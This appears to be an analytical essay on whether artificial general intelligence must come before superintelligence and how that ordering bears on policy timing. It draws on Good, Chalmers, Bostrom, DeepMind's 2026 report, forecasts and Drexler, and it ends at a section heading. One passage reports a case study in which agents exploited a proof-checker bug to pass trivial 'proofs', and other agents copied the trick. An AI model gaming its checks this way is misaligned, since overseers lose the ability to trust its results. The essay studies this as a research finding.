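# Does AGI Have to Come Before Superintelligence, and Would It Matter for Policy?

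## The AGI-then-superintelligence model and its premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work people do, about as well as they do it. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that is far better than people at nearly all of that work. The usual forecast is that AGI will come first and lead to superintelligence, because a machine that can do what people do can also do the research that produces better machines. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that humans may create human-level AI this century, and that it may lead "fairly rapidly" to systems whose abilities far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole.

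Much planning relies on this standard sequence. If it holds, AGI is the last recognisable stage before a much larger change, and governments and companies can sensibly ask when AGI will come and what they should have ready by then. But the forecast depends on several assumptions, and the people who developed it did not all make the same ones, since the statistician who first proposed it in 1959 hardly expected an AGI stage.

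### Defining the two stages

Definitions of AGI differ widely. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) tabulates several. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defines AGI as any intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's or better. Another definition in the table requires AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. People using these two definitions could disagree by years about when AGI arrived, and a system that met the second would already be most of the way to superintelligence. From here on, AGI means a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks.

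The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition requires both a large margin and breadth, so a chess engine does not qualify, because it greatly exceeds people in only one domain.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, puts terms such as AGI and superintelligence on one grid. The rows show performance, or how a system compares with people on a given task. The columns show generality, or the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The performance levels start at 0 (no AI) and rise through Emerging, Competent (the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th) and Virtuoso (the 99th) to Superhuman (better than everyone). Systems are either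 narrow or general. A narrow system does one clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, according to the heading as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024).

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as the grid's example of a Virtuoso narrow system. AlphaFold belongs one row higher, in the top row, because it does a single job, predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, better than any human specialist. Although narrow systems had reached the top row, the AI systems of about 2024 had reached only Emerging, near the bottom of the general column.

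This is consistent with the standard sequence, which describes progress up the general column and makes no claim about when narrow systems arrive. But it shows that a machine ability can become superhuman without first passing through human level. AlphaFold, for example, was never only as good as an average structural biologist. It also leaves open whether a narrow system, or one between narrow and general, could matter as much as AGI before AGI arrives. The grid is little help with intermediate systems because it classes every system as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose objection *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records, criticize Morris and colleagues for treating generality as a yes-or-no property. They propose five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system masters. Their scale would have a separate place for a system that is superhuman at programming,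 mathematics and finding software flaws but mediocre elsewhere.

### Good and Vinge

The reasoning behind the sequence is older than the term AGI. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, gave three versions of it within a few years. In a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he supposed that somebody designs a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and has it design a better one. An "explosion" follows, and people hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He evidently meant good enough at designing machines, and the passage doesn't require the machine to match a person at anything else.

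*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) also describes how costs would rise with a machine's intelligence. Good thought the main difficulty would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton "and better" would cost only a small percentage more than that. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor.

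The most quoted version came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

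Human level barely figures in any of this. Good judged in the 1965 paper that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, and that going on to ultraintelligence would probably only double the cost. On those numbers nobody has much reason to stop at AGI, or even to notice passing it. (His dates were poor. In 1962 he guessed 1978.)

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did more than anyone to popularise the word "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over the driving of progress and existing models of the future stop working. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he listed four ways of getting there:

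- people develop superhumanly intelligent computers;
- large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- the links between people and computers grow so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biologists improve the human intellect directly.

Only the first of these contains the standard sequence. Vinge argues that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is little doubt that they can construct something more intelligent shortly afterwards. The other three need no human-level machine at any point. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier road than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in people. He also said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

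### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. He starts from three definitions. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

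Researchers set these thresholds at different levels. A system that slightly outperforms every person at everything has reached the top of the Morris grid, but Chalmers would class it only as AI+. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measures superintelligence against large organisations of people instead of individuals.

In paraphrase, the argument runs:

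1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will exist soon afterwards, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon afterwards, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers deliberately kept the timescales loose, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. In 2010, he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat better than even.

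Chalmers gives two main arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and a simulation that behaves like a person counts as AI. The other is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Some philosophers reply that a simulated brain would not really understand anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it is conscious.

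The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, and simulating a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning, artificial evolution and ordinary programming all look extendible, so anyone who reaches human-level intelligence with one of them can probably exceed it soon after. To reject this premise, one has to believe either that human intelligence is at or near an upper limit, or that people are just clever enough to build systems that match their own intelligence but not systems that exceed it. Chalmers reasonably finds neither very plausible.

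The third premise introduces Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose the first AI+ exceeds its creator's intelligence by δ. If it can design a machine that exceeds its own intelligence by at least δ, and each successor can do the same, enough generations will produce AI++. This argument depends on a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural threat to the argument. In his example, a 10% gain yields only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if the series continued forever, the compounded improvement would be about 21%, far short of superintelligence. He responds that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences in results, as an average person in Turing's place would not have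 helped create the computer. He adds that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce some of the same effects.

AGI serves only as evidence in this argument. Building it would show that people have found a method that reaches human level and probably does not stop there. In the second premise, people extend that method. In the third, the loop starts with AI+, a machine already more intelligent than any human. Neither step needs a machine of average human ability to design anything, which is sensible, since the average human cannot design an AI. Chalmers mentions that simulated brains on fast hardware, or in large clusters, could speed up the route to AI+, but his argument does not depend on this.

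Every line of the argument includes the qualifier "absent defeaters." For Chalmers, a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters include disasters, resource shortages, disinclination and active prevention, and he thinks the last two, which are motivational, are the most likely. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard the argument as a talk and criticized it in a piece on the site of the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. He complained that the clause rules out anything that may get in the way, and that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper answers both complaints by defining the three terms and distinguishing defeaters from failures of the premises. For instance, if returns to intelligence diminish too fast, Chalmers counts that as making the third premise false,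 not as a defeater.

Another philosopher, Prinz, concluded that the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters, which seems the more useful lesson. Laws, treaties and company decisions to hold back are all defeaters. So the argument describes what happens if nobody with the power to stop the process stops it. A government cannot use the argument to predict what will happen, because the outcome depends partly on what that government chooses.

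### What generality contributes

Good defines the ultraintelligent machine by its superiority at all intellectual activities, but his argument for an intelligence explosion relies on only one of them, the design of machines. A machine that far surpassed people at machine design but could not follow a conversation would set off the same explosion. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) allow for this possibility, commenting that such a machine may surpass people in all intellectual activities or only in some.

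Chalmers has a second argument, which replaces general intelligence with some particular ability G, such as programming. Suppose that people can create a system with δ times as much G as they have, where δ is more than 1. Suppose also that G is self-amplifying, meaning that if a designer's G is multiplied by δ, the G of the best system it can create goes up by at least the same factor. Then the first machine has δ times the human level of G, the second can have at least δ² times, the third δ³, and so on. A hundredfold gain takes seven generations if each one doubles G, and forty-nine if each adds 10%.

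This would be an explosion in programming, though, and people mostly care about other things, such as science, war, peace and happiness. Chalmers must also assume that some ability people do care about, H, rises along with G, or at least that the ability to create systems with H does. He finds this more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy, and he warns that abilities which go together in humans need not go together in machines. Generality is the assumption that they do, so that an explosion in one skill extends to everything else.

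A defender of the sequence can make the stronger claim that an AI needs generality to do AI research without waiting for people. The work takes several skills. Researchers choose problems, write code, run experiments, notice when a result looks wrong and argue for more computers. A system that excels at four of these but is very bad at the fifth has to wait for a person to do it, and the loop then runs at the person's speed. Chalmers himself leans this way. He allows that the best path to intelligence may run through general intelligence, and he expects deliberately limited systems to be at most a first step.

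This is probably the best reason to keep generality in the forecast, but it supports something narrower than AGI. The gaps that would hold up the loop are gaps in AI research ability. A system without any of those gaps could still be poor at law or at comforting the bereaved, and a system at the median human level on everything could not replace specialists who are far above the median. It is also coherent to expect self-improvement before AGI. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) places "Self-Improving AI" below "Baby AGI", and full AGI above both. Its "Self-Improving AI" level requires, among other things, seven consecutive days of improvement in at least one domain. The scale is a proposal and does not provide evidence about what will happen.

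### The six premises

Bostrom's 2014 book turned attention to the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which he called the takeoff. It might last decades, or months, or hours, and the faster it went, the likelier it was that one project would finish too far ahead for anyone to check it. The philosopher Thorstad, a critic of this line of thought, counts Good, Chalmers and Bostrom among its chief defenders. By then the forecast had picked up most of what it carries in policy debates. In that fuller form it has six premises:

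- Generality: ability rises across most tasks together.
- Order: nothing else has decisive effects before AGI does.
- Self-improvement: general systems build better ones.
- Interval: the AGI stage lasts long enough for people to notice it and use it.
- Single system: the change happens in one system or one project.
- Decision point: the choices that matter hang on AGI's arrival.

Not every use of the model requires all six premises. Predicting that superintelligence will come requires only some form of self-improvement and enough generality for the result to count as superintelligence. Using that prediction for planning would also require the interval and the decision point, which have the least support in the founding texts.

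Good came close to denying that there would be any interval between AGI and superintelligence. In 1959 he thought a mechanical brain would be of little use until it neared a critical size, so the world would pass from having no good machines to having a large number of excellent ones after "only a very short transition period". He wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen that period and give people a chance to adapt. Vinge expected the triggering event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers, who would think they were only tweaking some parameters. Chalmers gave "within decades" as an upper limit and thought "within years" would not be unreasonable.

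Good also gave a reason to doubt the order premise. He wrote in 1962 that even if machines had a ceiling well short of genius, they would almost certainly transform scientific research and trading methods. Chalmers notes that the recursive path need not start at human level. A system far less intelligent overall could start it if it could improve itself or design better systems, although in 2010 his only examples were theoretical designs and, loosely, evolution.

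Self-improvement requires willingness as well as ability. Good observed that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Chalmers lists the same reluctance among his defeaters. He adds that a single AI+ that greatly valued creating its successors could overcome this reluctance if it came first, but that other AI+ systems might keep it in check if it came later.

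That possibility is already hard to square with the single-system premise, and Good raised a further difficulty. He expected intelligent machines to link up, and thought that if they communicated closely enough it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. In *Fund UberTool?*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a company, UberTool Corp, that has picked out a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to spend millions on rounds of mutual improvement while keeping the main gains to itself. There is a single project, but the ability is spread across a collection of tools. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding draws on the writer Ramez Naam to object to the whole idea of improvement from within. Vinding argues that people build and improve tools with an enormous conglomerate of existing ones, which each new tool tends to join. If that continues,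 it will be hard for a lone project to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

Good, Vinge and Chalmers offer no argument for treating AGI's arrival as the decision point, and some of their advice counts against it. Good said that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Chalmers asks which values and limits people should build into AI and AI+. Those choices have to be made at the design stage, before AGI arrives.

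### Three ways to become strategically obsolete

A forecast is strategically obsolete for a decision-maker when knowing whether and when its stages will occur would no longer change what they should do. The AGI-then-superintelligence forecast could become obsolete in this sense if people or machines build superintelligence without first building AGI, if the AGI stage is too blurred or too short to act on, or if decisive effects come before it.

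Whether anyone can skip AGI depends on whether the term means *at least* or *about* human-level intelligence. Chalmers defines AI as *at least* average human intelligence. Under that definition, every superintelligence is also an AI, so AGI cannot come later than superintelligence. That ordering is true by definition, but it is uninformative because the two could arrive at the same time. If AGI instead means *about* human-level intelligence, the claim that it must come first could be false. For example, a system could be far above every human at half of all cognitive tasks and well below average at the other half, an extreme case of what people call uneven or jagged capability. If its developers then fixed the weak half with a single new method that overshot the human range there too, the system would become superintelligent without ever having been about as good as a person at most things.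 Vinge's networks and amplified humans would also bypass the human-level stage, as would the customers in Good's scenario, who pay double for ultraintelligence.

Even if AGI is a real stage, it can still fail as a signal because people cannot agree that it has begun. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, points out that "human-level" might mean doing a task as well as a person at any cost, or doing it for what a person would cost. The two could arrive years apart and would have quite different social consequences. The Morris grid does not settle such questions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival ways of adjudicating claims about AGI, credits the grid with making generality explicit, but finds that it offers no single threshold, does not fully specify how human percentiles map to levels, and has no set procedure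 for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Testing is also a problem because, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), existing efforts do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance, which makes it harder for policymakers to design effective governance.

None of that makes AGI a meaningless idea. Doctors act on fevers even though nobody can say exactly what temperature a fever starts at, but they have thermometers and broadly agree on how to read them. Better tests could make AGI similarly measurable, in which case its vague boundary would be a temporary problem. The tests would still not help much if the AGI stage were over within a week.

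A system short of AGI could also have decisive effects. For example, a program could find software flaws faster than people can repair them without having the general abilities that AGI requires. If such a program shifted enough power or did enough damage, governments would have to make their main choices then, and the date of AGI would be a poor guide to the timing. But a narrow system is not decisive just because it is superhuman. AlphaFold changed structural biology but left most public policy unchanged. Anyone who claims that the important effects will come before AGI therefore needs to name the effect and the decision it would force.

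### Why truth and usefulness come apart

Suppose the forecast is right and superintelligence follows AGI by six months. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law and put it into force, and that starts work when AGI arrives, will finish eighteen months after superintelligence does. Waiting for AGI is therefore useless to that legislature, even though the forecast is correct. The same forecast is very useful to a company that can halt a training run in a day. Whether the forecast is obsolete thus depends on how fast its user can act. An accurate prediction of AGI's date could let the legislature finish in time, but only if the prediction came more than eighteen months before AGI and enough legislators believed it.

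A correct forecast is also useless when the right action is the same whatever it predicts. For example, protecting a trained AI model's files from theft makes sense whether AGI is two years away or twenty, and even if a narrow hacking system comes first. Knowing the order of events therefore doesn't help someone decide whether to protect the files, though it might help them decide how much to spend on it.

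If the sequence is false, superintelligence could emerge from a large collection of specialised systems with no AGI among them. A government that expected AGI first might have prepared by hiring people who can test models and requiring developers to report serious incidents, and these measures would still give it much of what it needs. A shared milestone, even a mistaken one, also gives people who agree on little else a way to discuss timing, and it can attract money and staff to work that would otherwise wait.

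A false sequence is harmful mainly when it leads people to delay action. If a government puts off testing for hacking ability until AGI is near because it expects nothing decisive earlier, its policy depends on the order premise and will fail badly if that premise is false. If it uses AGI as a rough deadline for work it plans to do anyway, the same error does little harm. Before basing a policy on the sequence, it helps to identify which of the six premises that policy needs. Often it will need only one or two, and they may not be the ones people argue about.

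## Google DeepMind's 2026 report on the passage from AGI to superintelligence

Using AGI as a signal to act works only if some time passes between AGI and superintelligence. The fullest recent account of that transition is *From AGI to ASI*, which Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and have revised since. Its fourteen authors include Shane Legg, one of the company's founders, and Marcus Hutter, whose theory of ideal intelligence provides the scale they use. They take the first stage of the standard sequence as given and ask what happens after human-level AGI, whenever it arrives. They spend little time on whether something else might have decisive effects first.

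### A scale with no mark at human level

Genewein and colleagues also put AGI at the median human level. They define superintelligence as AI that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts at virtually everything. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of experts, a group about the size of an entire research field, working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They limit the technology because people with unlimited tools could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem.

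These definitions put the two stages very far apart. A system that performed at expert level on everything but never above it would fall between them, though the report acknowledges that such a system would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. So the time from AGI to superintelligence, by these definitions, can include a long period in which AI already outperforms almost any individual at almost anything. Much of what governments worry about could happen during that period.

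Behind both definitions is the Legg-Hutter score, a measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. It adds up how well an agent does at every task a computer could in principle simulate, and gives simpler tasks more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ

π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning a world with a rule for handing out rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs ten bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs twenty. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer could run it, and nobody can compute the score.

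Genewein and colleagues therefore use the score to think about intelligence, not to test systems. On this scale intelligence is a continuum, and the formula doesn't refer to people. The median human and the cleverest human each have a score, but neither score is special, so they see no need to say exactly where AGI begins. Drawing the line at the median person rather than, say, the 90th percentile is a convention, like setting adulthood at 18. They also point out that two agents with similar scores can have very different skills, so a system could match a person's score and still be unable to do that person's job.

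A continuous scale can still have important points on it. One would be the level of ability at which AI can take over AI research, though that level need not coincide with AGI.

The authors expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start, because current models are already superhuman in many respects but not general enough. This blurs the AGI line further, since the date of AGI then depends on the skills that develop most slowly. A system that writes software far better than most people but cannot keep to a plan for a month is not yet AGI, and by the time it can, its software skill may have been changing the world for years. The authors similarly suggest that society may go through a series of transformative changes across science and technology, rather than a single one when human-level AGI arrives.

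### Four pathways

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways to get from AGI to superintelligence. Developers could follow several at once, and progress on one would help the others.

Scaling, which means using more computation, larger models and more data, is the only pathway with a record long enough to extrapolate from. But extra computation may not keep increasing ability. Even in chess, computation alone achieves little, and strong engines rely on good shortcuts to avoid searching an unmanageable number of positions. Developers may also run out of high-quality human text later this decade, although they could replace some of it with simulations and model-generated data.

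A second possibility is a new paradigm, such as a very different architecture or a different kind of chip. The authors distinguish this from improvements like longer memory and learning on the job, some of which they think AGI will need anyway. Nobody can forecast a paradigm shift, so one could end the AGI stage soon after it began, with no sign of it in earlier trends.

In the third pathway, many AGI systems work together as a company or trade with one another in a market, and the group becomes far more capable than its members. The discussion of Drexler's AI services below covers whether groups of agents achieve this in practice.

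Recursive self-improvement is the fourth, and the authors divide it into three mechanisms that they compare with human evolution. In the genetic version, AI writes better code and designs better hardware for its successors. In the memetic version, it produces things that later systems can learn from, such as proofs, software tools and worked solutions. AlphaZero reached superhuman chess and Go this way, by learning from its own games while its basic design stayed the same. In the cooperative version, agents specialise, and the group uses the saved resources to add more agents and specialise further. The authors don't claim to know how any of this would go. Ability could explode or the process could taper off quickly, and there is no historical case to fit a model to.

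The pathways would give outsiders different amounts of warning. Scaling needs data centres and power stations, which take years to build and are hard to hide. One company could develop a better algorithm in a few months, and the public might first learn of it when the company releases a product that uses it.

### If the models stop improving

The most interesting argument in the report concerns what happens if AI research stalls just as individual systems reach human level. It starts from what the authors call effective compute, which treats better software as though it were additional hardware. They multiply three yearly growth rates. Computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, investment in hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, meaning that each year it takes a third as much computation to reach a given standard:

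1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

The report rounds this down to tenfold a year and warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower. One estimate it cites puts the algorithmic gains at sixfold, which would double the total. If investment stayed flat, the total would still be 4.5-fold a year.

Genewein and colleagues consider a first AGI so expensive that its developer can run only 1,000 copies. They calculate that tenfold annual growth would allow 10,000 copies after one year and, after five, either 100 million copies or a million running a hundred times faster. The first row below is their example, and the other two apply the same arithmetic to slower growth.

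| Yearly growth in effective compute | Copies after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 4.5-fold (investment stops growing) | 4,500 | 91,000 | 1.8 million |
| Threefold (only algorithms improve) | 3,000 | 27,000 | 243,000 |

If the "tens of thousands" of experts in the report's standard for superintelligence means 30,000, they do 300,000 years of work in ten years. A million copies, each working as well and as fast as one expert, would do that work in about four months. With 4.5-fold growth, the 91,000 copies available after three years would need a little over three more years. The organisation could then do what only a whole research field could do before, even though no individual copy had become more intelligent.

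Adding up working years like this makes the argument look stronger than it is in at least three ways. The threefold gain comes mainly from studies of the computation needed to train a model, but the number of copies depends on the computation needed to run one, which may not fall at the same rate. The copies are also AGIs, so on some tasks they are only as good as the median person, and a million people of average mathematical ability can't replace one good mathematician. Finally, some work can't be split up, because each step has to wait for the one before. The authors accept much of this. They call it an open question which kinds of problem large groups can solve, and whether near-identical copies would gain from cooperating as people with different specialities do. Still, they think it likely that large enough groups of human-level AGIs would be superhuman at least in a quantitative sense,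 which seems right for work that can be divided and checked.

So a plateau in the models would preserve the AGI stage only if the supply of computation also leveled off or large groups of models turned out to be of little use.

### Human level as a stopping place

Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that AI would probably pass human level without stopping or even slowing down. The difference between a dull person and a brilliant one looks enormous to people, but it is small on a scale that includes mice and possible machines. An AI that had taken decades to reach the bottom of the human range might therefore cross that range quickly.

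Genewein and colleagues add reasons specific to digital systems. A developer can copy an AI with everything it has learned, run it faster on better hardware, and let thousands of copies share their experience directly. An AI's working memory can also be far larger than a person's. All these advantages grow with more computation, so a machine that reasoned exactly like a person would already differ from a person in what it could get done. They write that AI would stall at exactly human level only if several of the bottlenecks they list were hard blockers. They think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely either to stall before AGI or to move on fairly smoothly to at least a weak form of superintelligence.

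Most of those bottlenecks, such as shortages of money, electricity or training text, could delay AGI just as easily as superintelligence, so they are little help in estimating the time between the two. But two of the bottlenecks are specifically related to human-level ability.

One possible obstacle is the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis of Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors. Current models learn mostly from human writing, in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause. Lerchner worries that a system trained this way can recombine those concepts but cannot form new ones. The report gives the example of a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models but only on the science known before Newton. It seems very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. If the barrier is real, an AI would have to find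 new concepts in raw observations and test them by experiment, which can go no faster than the chemical reactions or living organisms being studied. Individual systems might then stay near human level for a long while, although the report notes that large groups of them might still go beyond it.

The other is the evaluation problem. Developers improve a model by scoring what it does, and for difficult work the scores usually depend on human answers or judges. Above human level, there are no better answers to compare the model's with. Automatic scoring is an alternative, but agents under pressure find its faults. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which a group of agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it rewrite a problem into a trivial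 one. Some agents copied the trick, while others objected and tried to alert the organisers. A self-improvement loop that rewarded such "proofs" would soon make agents better at cheating instead of mathematics.

Go is the usual counterexample to a human ceiling on AI. In his 2024 essay *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner recalls that AlphaGo first learned from the best human games, then played against itself and quickly became superhuman. It's a good example, but Go has rules that settle who won. Programming and mathematics are partly like this, since tests can show that a program is wrong and a computer can check a formal proof, but foreign policy is not. AI will probably pass human level first in areas where results are easy to check, which again suggests a very uneven AGI.

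A different objection is that returns to intelligence may fall. Second Thoughts' blog essay *Intermediate Superintelligence*, written when GPT-4 was new, starts from how far computers lead people in different tasks. Their lead is astronomical in multiplication and much smaller in chess. Perhaps it shrinks as tasks become more open-ended, in which case there may not be much room to improve on a talented human. The essay's claim that computers could not yet compete with people at software engineering has dated badly. The general point could still be true, and the essay leaves it open.

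Research may also get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that sustaining Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They answer that AI researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, an 18-fold increase takes about 15 months. They acknowledge that it would take longer on a fixed budget, because part of that growth comes from spending more. At 4.5-fold growth a year, it would take nearly two years, still far less than the half-century it took with human researchers. But the calculation covers only the AI researchers' thinking and leaves out the computers and time their experiments would need.

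Governments could also lengthen the AGI stage on purpose by capping progress in response to accidents, job losses or military misuse, though the authors suspect that rivalry between countries would work against any cap. They assume that researchers will have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims people intend, well enough even after AGI. They say this is not a given, but leave the question out of their analysis to concentrate on the technology. If the assumption is false, developers may be unable to trust AGI systems to do research unsupervised, which would slow the passage to superintelligence. Or they may use the systems anyway, which would make the passage much more dangerous without slowing it.

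### Forecasts of the gap

Experts once expected a fairly long gap between AGI and superintelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, to which 170 of about 550 invited people replied. The survey asked respondents to suppose that a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to estimate the chance that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years after that. The median estimates were 10% and 75%.

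The medians were 5% and 50% among the most-cited AI researchers, but 15% and 90% among people who had attended conferences on AGI. The conference group supplied 72 of the replies, so the overall figure leans towards the views of people who already took AGI seriously. But even they thought a gap of under two years was unlikely. Anyone who believed the survey could have treated AGI as an ample early warning of superintelligence.

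In his 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner argued for a much shorter gap, with AI possibly going from AGI to superintelligence in less than a year. He expected AI companies to be able to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers soon after AGI. Algorithmic efficiency was improving about threefold a year, so a decade of progress would be worth a factor of 100,000, and he argued that automated researchers could make that progress in a year. He accepted that a shortage of computers for experiments would be the main constraint, and assumed that all these researchers would speed up progress only tenfold. In his slower version, the last parts of a researcher's job are hard to automate, which adds a couple of years. His AGI is already as good as an expert AI researcher, so someone who defines AGI as matching the median human should expect a longer gap.

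Second Thoughts defends the slow view, in which AI is only modestly better than people for a messy period of years, if not decades. Its reasons are that training runs take time and money and that much AI research is routine. The author admitted not knowing whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI development, a range that shows how little anyone could derive from first principles.

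The most direct recent figures come from the forecasting platform Metaculus, where the question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, written by the user casens in 2021, asks about the wait for the first superintelligent AI. In July 2025, 320 forecasters had a median of 29.9 months. The middle half of the forecast ran from about 8 months to 10 years, and the forecasters put a 12% chance on more than 50 years. The median had been 42.2 months in November 2024, about a year longer.

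That is weak evidence. Metaculus has a related question, written by Matthew_Barnett, about a superintelligent oracle, a system that answers questions but pursues no goals of its own. Its median rose slightly, from 19.7 months in December 2024, when 231 people had answered, to 22.4 months in October 2025. These figures also predate the models of 2026.

Metaculus has separate questions on when the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI, which has to meet a higher standard, will arrive. In July 2026 the median dates were more than three years apart. If superintelligence follows weak AGI by about two and a half years, it arrives before the stricter kind of AGI. This is probably loose forecasting and not a considered belief that AI will skip a stage, since medians from different questions don't combine neatly and different people answered them at different times. But it does show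 how much any estimate of the gap between AGI and superintelligence depends on which definition of AGI is used.

### How much warning is enough

Whether a gap is long enough depends on two delays. Call the gap *g*. Let *r* be the time it takes the relevant people to agree that AGI has arrived, and *a* the time they then need to act. AGI is a usable warning only if

g > r + a

The company that can halt a training run in a day needs a gap of little more than a month between AGI and superintelligence, if it recognises AGI from its own tests within a month. Under the July 2025 Metaculus forecast, the chance of a gap that long is better than three in four. A regulator that already has the legal powers needs nine months, six to be convinced and three to issue orders. Under the same forecast, the chance that it would be too late is slightly more than one in four. The legislature with its two-year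 process needs 30 months if it takes six to be convinced, and its chance of acting in time is about even. If Aschenbrenner's one-year gap is right, the legislature would be too late and the regulator would have three months to spare. If the gap is a decade, all three can wait for AGI before acting.

Governments have some control over *a*. They can pass a law in advance that takes effect when AGI arrives, which removes most of the two years. The delay then depends mainly on *r*, which the disagreement over definitions could make very long. If people took three years to agree that AGI had arrived, a two-year gap before superintelligence would be no use. Genewein and colleagues think that even superintelligence might be hard to recognise. No existing benchmark measures general ability above human level, and a superintelligence used only for mundane requests would not look very different from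 its predecessor.

The time available to prepare may also be shorter than these forecasts suggest. Second Thoughts puts the deadline for learning to manage smarter-than-human systems at the start of the intermediate period, when AI first becomes modestly better than people at almost everything. It also expects much of the necessary safety work to happen during that period, when people can practise on real systems and learn from some alarming but recoverable failures. Both can be right only if mistakes with the early systems are recoverable. If they aren't, people have to learn in the time between AGI and the first system slightly better than people. That could be very short, since the first AGI will already be superhuman at many of the tasks involved.

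## Drexler's AI services and agent collectives

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people could reach superintelligent ability in every field by building many task-focused systems, with no general agent at the centre. This contradicts an assumption behind every estimate of the gap between AGI and superintelligence, that AGI will be a particular machine whose arrival can be dated. If he is right, the single-system premise is false and the order premise is doubtful. Drexler, known until then mainly for his work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked, and parts of it respond directly to Bostrom's book.

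### Automating AI research one task at a time

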